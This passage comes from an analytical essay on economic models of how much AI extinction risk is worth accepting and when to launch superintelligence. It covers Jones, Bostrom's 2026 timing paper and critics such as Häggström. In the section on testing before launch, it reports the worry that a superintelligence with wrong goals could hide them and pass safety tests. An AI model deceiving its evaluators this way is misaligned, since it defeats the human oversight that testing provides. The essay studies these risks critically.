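With log utility, any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones found that conclusion unappealing, and he notes that most of the economics literature uses a gamma above 1. With a gamma of 2, the first doubling of consumption provides half of all the value that unlimited growth in consumption could add.

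### Running a dangerous machine

The simpler of his two models treats AI as a machine that society can switch off. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using the machine as long as another year's growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 1 per cent of the value of life, which matches the gain in consumption once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. The ratio is six today and rises as people get richer.

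| Gamma | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should never use the AI, whichever of these gammas is right. Using it would be worthwhile only if a year of life were worth less than five times annual consumption, and it is already worth more than that. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the result matters because it shows how sharply the advice changes with the risk. With log utility, raising the annual risk from 1 to 2 per cent reduces the recommended period of use from forty years to zero.

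The gains from these gambles are also surprisingly small. With log utility, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to raise its expected welfare by about 12 per cent. With a gamma of 2, it accepts a 4 per cent chance for a gain of about 1.4 per cent. A small mistake in estimating the risk could easily wipe out that gain.

### A single gamble

In the richer model, the whole risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI. Refusing it has a better outcome than in the illustration above, because consumption still grows at 2 per cent a year. The table gives the break-even risks Jones calculated.

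| Gamma | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Without longer lives, the break-even risk of an immediate singularity is 7.1 per cent at a gamma of 2 and 2.6 per cent at a gamma of 3, compared with 14 and 8 per cent in the illustration. The whole difference comes from ordinary growth, which would bring people close to the ceiling anyway, but later. At a gamma of 2, a future of infinite consumption is worth only about 8 per cent more than the ordinary future.

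The break-even risk depends heavily on gamma. At 1.5, which other economists treat as a central estimate, the same formula gives about 17 per cent. Economists estimate gamma from choices such as how much people save, then extrapolate to people a thousand times richer than we are, for whom nobody has measured it. If wealth could buy greater mental powers, as Bostrom suggested in 2003, and make life ten times as good as it is now, the ceiling of 7 would be wrong and the break-even risk would go back up to about 90 per cent.

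### Why longer lives change the answer

In the last two columns, a successful AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. An extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year, whereas the ceiling limits the value of extra consumption. Jones says lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units" because both change a person's chance of being alive.

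Jones's planner gives each future year 1 per cent less weight than the one before, in addition to the 1 per cent annual chance of death. The value placed on each successive year so falls by 2 per cent, which makes a constant stream of good years worth 50 years in total. Halving the death rate slows the decline to 1.5 per cent and raises the total to about 67 years. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25 per cent, even without any rise in consumption.

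At a gamma of 2, infinite consumption alone justifies a risk of up to about 7 per cent, while doubling our lifespans with ordinary growth justifies up to about 26 per cent. The median AI researcher put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 per cent in the 2023 survey and 10 per cent in the 2024 survey. If those were the right probabilities for this gamble, infinite consumption alone would justify taking it at 5 per cent but not at 10, and if AI could also double our lifespans, the gamble would be justified at either risk.

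The model simply assumes that the ceiling doesn't apply to the extra years. In one of his 2026 models, Bostrom applies diminishing returns to years of life as well.

### What the planner counts

Jones imagines a planner who adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date and discounts the future. The results depend only on the discount rate minus the birth rate, a difference he sets at 1 per cent. Planners who care about different people can therefore accept the same risks. One might use a discount rate of 1 per cent and a birth rate of zero, which counts only people now alive. Another might count future people too, using a birth rate of 1 per cent, but discount everyone's future at 2 per cent.

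Neither gives much weight to the distant future. Everything after the first thousand years makes up about two-billionths of the total, so the vast populations in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" add almost nothing to it.

If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the risk worth taking falls towards zero as the planner discounts the future less, because an endless future is at stake and a singularity can improve each year of it only slightly. If AI also halves mortality, the risk worth taking rises instead. With very little discounting, Jones finds a break-even risk of about 91 per cent for a singularity at a gamma of 2 or 3. One reason is that he holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a constant number of births each year, doubling the length of life doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 per cent.

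The result depends on the world having room for those extra people. If it can hold only a fixed number, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of life-years stays the same. On the impersonal view, longer lives would then be no reason to accept the extinction risk, though people now alive would still gain a great deal.

The acceptable risk also depends on whose consumption the planner considers. The figure of six comes from the United States, but extinction would kill everyone, and most people are much poorer than the average American. In the illustration above, with a gamma of 2, the average American would accept a risk of up to 14 per cent for infinite consumption. Someone with half the average American's consumption would accept up to 29 per cent, and someone with twice as much would accept only 7 per cent. By this reasoning, the people who run AI companies should be among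 the most cautious, because they are rich.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suspect the opposite. They think a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the decision, and that the careers of such people suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. They also question whether we can infer how humanity should treat its own extinction from a parameter that describes how individuals spread their consumption over time. A person may accept a risk of dying partly because others will survive and have children, but that reason doesn't apply if everyone dies together. Jones concedes that his planner is indifferent between a tenth of the population dying and a 10 per cent chance that everybody does.

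Growiec and Prettner find far lower tolerances in their own calculations. With a gamma of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 per cent and growth of 30 per cent a year, their planner accepts only a 0.28 per cent risk of immediate extinction. (The text of the paper gives 0.0028 per cent, but its table lists 0.0028 as a probability.) The main reason is the high value they place on life, rather than people's dislike of risk. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life becomes worthless, which makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. Utility is then already almost at its maximum, so growth can add little. The figure of six years of consumption, which comes from what people actually pay to avoid danger, is much easier to believe.

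Discounting also produces an odd result in their model. The planner who refuses a 0.3 per cent chance of extinction now would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over.

### Waiting for a safer launch

The single gamble has a fixed risk, and society must either take the gamble or refuse it. Jones acknowledges that investing in safety might lower the risk, in which case waiting could be best. His break-even figures then apply only once waiting no longer helps.

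Binder's rule for that choice was to wait as long as growing safety adds more to the chance of success than the background risk takes away. If the danger of launching, d, falls at a rate k a year and the background risk is h a year, the best time to launch is when kd = h(1 − d), which gives

d = h/(h + k).

Binder assumes the value of success is so large that the years before the launch don't matter, so his result doesn't depend on that value. Those years do count when gamma is 2, because life before a singularity is then already nearly as good as life after it.

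The two models can be combined to estimate the best time to launch. Suppose that the launch risk is 10 per cent today and falls at 10 per cent a year, that there is no background risk of extinction, and that the other figures are Jones's, with a gamma of 2. If AI would bring infinite consumption but would not lengthen lives, it is best to wait about 18 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 1.7 per cent. If it would also halve mortality, the best wait is about five and a half years, when the risk is 5.8 per cent. Both risks are well below the break-even levels of 7 and 30 per cent, because launching at break-even is only as good as never launching, and waiting longer can be better than either.

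Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses in "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk". In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and reported that some pauses were optimal after all.

The benefits may also arrive later than the danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only when machines can do nearly all the tasks in a chain of production, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest. But a bad actor could do great harm by using AI to break a single link, for instance by hacking a virology laboratory. If infinite consumption came 20 years after the gamble instead of at once, the break-even risk at a gamma of 2 would fall from 7.1 to about 3.3 per cent.

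### When standing still is dangerous

These calculations assume that refusing AI carries no extinction risk, though people still die of ordinary causes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines what happens if that assumption is wrong. It distinguishes the risk of having a dangerous technology from the risk of developing one. If a world with engineered viruses but no good defences faces a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, 50 years in that state carries a total risk of about 10 per cent. Moving through it twice as fast cuts the total to about 5 per cent, while staying in it forever makes catastrophe certain eventually.

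Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. As in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, risk can rise at first and then fall as people get richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the newer model, risk rises with technology, and a planner lowers it by giving up consumption. The outcome again depends on gamma. If gamma is above 1, risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 or less, people keep accepting the danger in exchange for more consumption, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

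In an example with a gamma of 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and the risk peaks in about 25 years. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise the chance of survival only modestly, by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a weaker argument for hurrying AI than it may seem, because it assumes that all technology accelerates together, defences included, and that a planner responds sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures stay on their old schedule, and the chance of survival drops to zero. They also find no clear advantage in speed when the danger comes from developing the technology. If building a superintelligence carries the same risk whenever it happens, building it sooner doesn't reduce that risk.

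*Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a revised version of the paper, criticises models in which stagnation carries no risk and concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero. This objection still matters because it can change Jones's figures substantially. If refusing AI left a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction that a successful singularity would remove, his break-even risk at a gamma of 2 would rise from 7.1 to 11.7 per cent, even if the singularity did not lengthen lives.

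### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. That would justify spending more than 10 per cent of GDP a year for a decade if the money removed the whole risk. The calculation places no value on future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

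He then considers less effective spending. In his main example, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Across ten million runs with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent, but it is zero in a third of them.

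Jones's main result is hard to reconcile with the value he places on a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or roughly $88,000 a person at his figure of $56,000 for yearly consumption. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count ten years of spending as one. If it counted the full cost, the best amount to spend in the main example would be zero.

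The simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. It implies that Americans should pay for safety as long as removing a percentage point of risk costs less than $100,000 a person, or about $34 trillion for a population of 340 million. Nobody knows what removing a percentage point would cost, and Jones had to assume a figure, as Salamon did in 2009. But at the $34 trillion threshold, a programme costing $34 billion would need to lower the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

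## Bostrom's 2026 model of whether and when to launch superintelligence

In Jones's model, longer lives justify a much bigger gamble than higher consumption does. Bostrom made length of life the main thing at stake in his February 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asked when humanity should launch a superintelligence if the aim is to give people now alive as many good years as possible.

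The paper develops the exception Bostrom made in "Astronomical Waste" for people who hold the person-affecting view. He says he won't argue that this view is correct, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work that "might never get done". He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a computer simulation and whether digital minds have moral standing.

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play roulette goes on living, whereas everyone now alive will die anyway, most within a few decades. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He therefore prefers his comparison with a heart patient, who might reasonably put off surgery if a better surgeon were on the way.

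### Now or never

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, because life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30. About 0.07 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die each year. If superintelligence produced medicine that kept everyone's annual risk of death at that level permanently, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

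Let x be the chance that the launch kills everybody. Launching gives people more expected years when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This is the break-even formula with V = 1,400 and S = 40. Bostrom also gives a general form, in which launching is better when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m1 is the rate after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. At a constant death rate of m, people live 1/m more years on average, so 40 more years gives an m0 of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and 1,400 more years gives an m1 of 1/1,400. Refusing to launch is worth q0/m0 and a successful launch is worth q1/m1. Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction in the formula.

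| Quality of life after launch | Break-even risk if people get 1,400 years | Break-even risk if people get 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

In the last column, superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves incurable. Someone who expects this, and no other improvement in life, should refuse to launch at any risk above one in three. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends at least as much on a forecast about medicine as on a view about risk.

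The risk in these formulas is the risk of extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of launching a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be higher still, plausibly as high as 100 per cent, because such a machine might not kill everyone. That would be true only if the survivors also got very long lives. If they were left with their ordinary 40 years, they would have gained nothing from the launch. Several readers objected that survivors might also fare far worse. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

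### How long to wait

Bostrom next adds the option of waiting, assuming that safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year. If the danger is d0 today and shrinks at rate k, it is d0 × e^(−kt) after t years. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining danger each year, k is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Someone who will see a launch in t years can then expect to live for

(1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − d0e^(−kt))/m1

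more years. The first part covers the years before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive when it happens, times the chance that it succeeds, times the length of life afterwards.

The best moment comes when waiting a little longer would cost as much as it gains. Suppose the danger has fallen to d. Waiting another year raises the chance of success by about kd, which is worth kd/m1 years, and it also provides about one more year of ordinary life. Against that, each person has a chance of m0 of dying during the year and so losing an expected (1 − d)/m1 years. The two sides balance when

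kd/m1 + 1 = m0(1 − d)/m1,

which rearranges to

d = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

In the paper's appendix, setting the derivative of life expectancy to zero gives the same answer. Apart from m1, that answer is Binder's rule with people's yearly death rate in place of humanity's yearly extinction risk.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining danger each year. The formula gives 0.0243/0.1304, so people should launch when the danger has fallen to about 19 per cent. That takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 years, or 9.4 years, matching the figure in Bostrom's table. A person's expected remaining life rises from 700 years with an immediate launch to about 910 years, even though about a fifth of the people now alive in the model die during the wait.

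The next table keeps the starting danger at 50 per cent and changes the speed of research.

| Danger removed each year | Launch once the danger is below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research finishes the job soon. The long waits come in between, and mostly when the starting danger is extreme. At a starting danger of 99 per cent, for example, it is worth waiting 58 years even if research removes only a tenth of a per cent of the danger each year. If research removes 1 per cent a year and the danger starts at 95 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years. (The paper's table has 14.3 years there, which is the correct figure for a starting danger of 80 per cent.)

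Assuming a million years of life after launch instead of 1,400 hardly changes the best wait, although one reader complained that 1,400 was an arbitrary choice and that a million would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case. In the example with a 50 per cent danger and 10 per cent progress, the wait shortens only from 9.4 to 9.1 years, because a longer life makes it more urgent to reach the launch alive and also more important that the launch succeeds. Assuming that superintelligence would add only 20 years has a larger effect, lengthening the best wait to about nineteen and a half years, by which time the danger should be down to 6.4 per cent.

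### The death rate during the wait

In the model, everybody has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The present death rate is only about 0.8 per cent, because most people are still far from old age. At the model's rate, 22 per cent of those now alive would die within ten years, compared with nearly 8 per cent at the present rate.

This changes the best time to launch, which depends on how fast people die during the wait, but not the 97 per cent figure, which depends only on average lifespans. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the example gives a wait of about 19.5 years instead of 9.4. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it had reached 1 per cent by the time of the launch, the best wait would be about 17 years, by which time the danger would have fallen to 8 per cent.

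Bostrom's waits are therefore too short even for someone who accepts his values and his estimates of the danger. The error is largest for the young. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so they would gain no life expectancy from launching this year instead of next.

### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom then changes his assumptions one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launch when research removes 10 per cent of the danger a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

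| Assumption | Danger today 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

At a starting danger of 1 or 5 per cent, the best choice is to launch at once in all four rows.

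Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, this lowers the break-even risk from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. The effect on timing is very large where research is slow, though it looks small in the table. If the danger is 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If research does not reduce that danger, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching.

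The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the best wait, but only up to a point. With a starting danger of 50 per cent, the best wait falls to 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and to 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. It never falls below about three and a half years, however good life becomes, because people who badly want that life also want to avoid ruining their chance of getting it. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, because people who discount the future more heavily are less willing to put off the better life. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if the quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

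To model risk aversion, Bostrom values x discounted, quality-adjusted years at x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), so that each further year adds less than the one before. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical figure from health economists' studies of how people value length of life. Jones's γ describes consumption, so the two can't be compared directly. In the example with a starting danger of 50 per cent, risk aversion lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and puts the danger at launch at 20.6 per cent. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results.

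A gamma of 0.26 is low, though. Someone with that gamma would accept a 40 per cent chance of dying today in return for doubling the years they have left. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin toss on those terms, and a 40 per cent risk hardly seems more tempting. With a gamma of 0.9, a person would accept a risk of about 7 per cent, which is much easier to believe. The break-even risk for a life of 1,400 years, without discounting or any improvement in quality, would then be 30 per cent. The highest gamma Bostrom tries is 0.35, so his conclusion holds for the range in the health studies. But those studies dealt with ordinary lifespans, and nobody has tested whether their results extend to a choice involving such long lives.

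### Pausing once the system exists

The model so far has assumed that the danger falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest just after developers had built an AGI and before they released it widely. Until the AGI is built, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what it will be like. Once it exists, they can experiment on it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

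In his scenarios the windfall has two stages. Research reduces the danger at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25 per cent for the following year. These 16 months cut the danger by almost half. At the 5 per cent a year he assumes before AGI in some scenarios, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. Progress then returns to about its pre-AGI rate for five years before slowing to 2 per cent a year.

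The table shows the best length of pause after AGI becomes available, assuming an ordinary rate of progress of 5 per cent a year. The dangers it lists are those of launching today, before any of this research is done.

| AGI becomes available | Danger 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
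| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same few answers recur because the stages end at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. Research slows at those points, so they are natural times to stop waiting. The table supports the modest conclusion that a pause is most valuable while research is unusually productive. It is not independent evidence that a pause of about a year would be right, because Bostrom chose the lengths of the stages and the speeds within them as illustrations.

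If people could also speed up the development of AGI, doing so is often best in the model. Suppose AGI would arrive in ten years and the danger today is 50 per cent. If that date is fixed, it is best to launch in 11.3 years, when the danger is about 16 per cent. If developers could have AGI today, it would be best to pause for 1.3 years and launch at a danger of about 26 per cent. People would accept an extra ten percentage points of extinction risk to launch ten years sooner. This assumes the windfall would cut the danger by the same proportion however hastily developers had built the system. If ten years of preparation would help researchers make better use of the finished system, there is less to gain by hurrying.

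The death rate could also change as AGI approaches. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, since new AI systems might help people make biological weapons or start wars, while new medicines need years of trials. In the scenario where AGI is available now and the danger is 80 per cent, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 6.3 to 2.6 years. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would be 18 years, or nearly 34 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent.

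One reader thought it strange that Bostrom, so careful about everything else in the paper, gave no probability for such a medical breakthrough. The omission is serious because a breakthrough would weaken the whole case for hurrying. In the simple model, with a danger of 50 per cent and 10 per cent progress, raising people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 200 years by other means would lengthen the best wait from 9.4 to about 24 years.

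### Testing before launch

Nobody would know exactly how dangerous a new system was, so Bostrom also considers a developer who learns about the danger from tests. At first the developer thinks the danger is equally likely to be any of seven figures between 1 and 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. Researchers run a test each time they remove another fifth of the danger, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to the remaining danger.

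By the time of the first test, the average estimate has fallen to 40 per cent. Under Bayes' theorem, a pass lowers it to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. The developer can then launch early after several passes or keep working after several failures, which is better than fixing a date in advance.

| Scenario | Average wait, without tests | With tests | Average danger at launch, without tests | With tests |
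|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, 10% progress after the windfall | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| AGI in 5 years, 10% progress before it and after the windfall | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

Testing raises expected utility by about 3 per cent in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. In the first case, the gain comes from allowing earlier launches, even though the average danger at launch rises slightly. So a developer who introduces tests isn't necessarily more cautious overall.

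In Bostrom's model, the tests are crude, but a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail them. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a superintelligence with the wrong goals may understand its situation well enough to hide them. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a run of passes would encourage developers to launch early for no good reason. Bostrom acknowledges that the tests are also no use to a developer who has already decided to launch.

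### Who should want to hurry

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live. If the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the simple formula tells someone with 10 years left to wait four months, when the danger would be 48 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should wait nearly 13 years, until it has fallen to 13 per cent. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable, so they should prefer an earlier launch.

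Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that they should want to launch sooner than his tables suggest, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from an early launch, though he doesn't calculate how much sooner. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

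The argument changes if the badly off are the people who have lived the fewest years. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer than that adds little. The best launch date would then be considerably later, because the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one.

Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people who hold it are picturing old age as it is now, with illness, pain and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their time, but weaker evidence about whether anyone would value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth.

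### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his practical advice in the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly towards AGI and then slow down before they release it, as a ship does when it approaches the dock. He expects a little extra time to improve safety most in this final stage.

Bostrom doesn't offer this as a policy, because no one controls the timing and a badly run pause could make things worse. A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again. It could also drive the work into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up until AI advanced in a sudden leap when the pause ended. A world body strong enough to enforce a pause might become tyrannical or never lift it.

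Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead on safety work, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says the leader is currently only a few months ahead. Many of the best pauses in his table last 1.3 years, so rivals would probably catch up before such a pause was over. Longer pauses would need government action or an agreement between countries such as the United States and China, which he thinks more likely to go wrong. This leaves a gap in his advice, because competing companies will hurry towards AGI without encouragement, while hardly anybody can carry out the pause that is supposed to follow. If developers hurry but do not pause, the 26 per cent danger in the example above becomes 50 per cent.

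The model does not put off the launch for ever, because its formula sets the level of danger at which to launch, not a date. One reader had worried that if it is best to wait nine years now, people next year, who will also have about 40 years left, might want to wait another nine. But after a year of progress the danger in the example is 45 per cent and the best remaining wait is 8.4 years. Bostrom does see a risk of endless delay from human psychology. Leaders might lose their nerve whenever the date arrived, or the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

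### Future people, and what people now alive want for them

Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, where the first commenter objected that people care about more than their own good years. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. The paper does discuss concern for family. Bostrom reasons that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so the two roughly cancel out. He also thinks AI could make the world easier to understand. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis from the impersonal view.

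Häggström points out that the cancelling works only among people alive today. Concern for future generations is not cancelled, because no future person benefits from a launch hurried for our sake.

Even a little concern for humanity's future justifies a much longer wait. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chance of having a future. In the main example, they would accept an expected 819 more years instead of the maximum of about 910. They could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the danger at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent. On the wholly impersonal view, with a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a wait of nearly 38 years and a danger of about 1 per cent.

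Another commenter said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a faint hope of immortality. The simple model doesn't imply this, because a gamble for 1,400 years of life needs a success probability of at least 1 in 35, and no medieval alchemist could have offered that. The objection is stronger against the values behind the model. If an alchemist could have offered a one-in-ten chance, the calculation would have favoured accepting it, and we would probably never have been born. On the person-affecting view, which considers only the people alive then, our absence would not have been a loss.

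Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He had written several earlier papers from the impersonal view, and he thought voters and governments were even further from that view than from the person-affecting one. His critic answered that people can care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to extinction. Both may be right, but if the person-affecting view is only one part of the mixture, the waits in the paper reflect only that part, and the calculations above suggest that including the others would lengthen them considerably.

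### One death for everybody

The comparison with surgery is flawed because a patient who dies on the operating table leaves other people behind, whereas human extinction would leave no one. Growiec and Prettner saw the same flaw in Jones's model. In Bostrom's model, the only difference between eight billion people dying one by one over the coming decades and all of them dying tomorrow is the number of years they lose.

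In a footnote, Bostrom says that we could also read the danger as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader used this to build a second gamble, in which a launch is certain to kill 97 per cent of people at random and the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. In the now-or-never model, this is exactly as good as Bostrom's gamble, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Almost anybody would call the second gamble an atrocity, yet it is better than Bostrom's for those who care at all about the future, because the survivors could have children.

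He replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high was acceptable. In his later models, the best wait with a 97 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress is nearly 16 years. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be different from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave some people with vastly more life than others.

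The point about inequality explains why someone might prefer the gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. The distinction between killing and allowing to die is weaker here. A company that launches a system it believes has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone is imposing that risk on other people, and the surgeon in Bostrom's comparison would need the patient's permission.

### Consent and misuse

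Häggström criticises the paper for not addressing consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody launches a superintelligence, but that requiring everyone to agree would be too much, since it would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people have the preferences assumed in the model. If you asked an average person what risk of everybody dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would think you were on drugs. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that such people haven't thought through their own interests, and he wouldn't accept that kind of paternalism when there is a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies.

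Bostrom told the first commenter that a surgeon can analyse the risks of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. Similarly, he said, we can study the consequences of different launch dates without settling who should choose one. This fairly describes what the formulas do, but it doesn't address Häggström's worry about how readers will use them.

The commenter expected people to cite the paper to support a vague claim that faster is better, then fall back on its narrow assumptions when challenged. Häggström makes the same complaint and blames Bostrom for choosing to publish this analysis first. Bostrom conceded that such misuse was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message". The paper contains many warnings, but its abstract includes the claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which a busy official is more likely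 to remember than the appendix on discount rates.

Häggström was especially afraid that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead. But in September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown of an extra year or two. That is about as long as many of the pauses in Bostrom's tables, though Bostrom would wait to pause until the system is finished.
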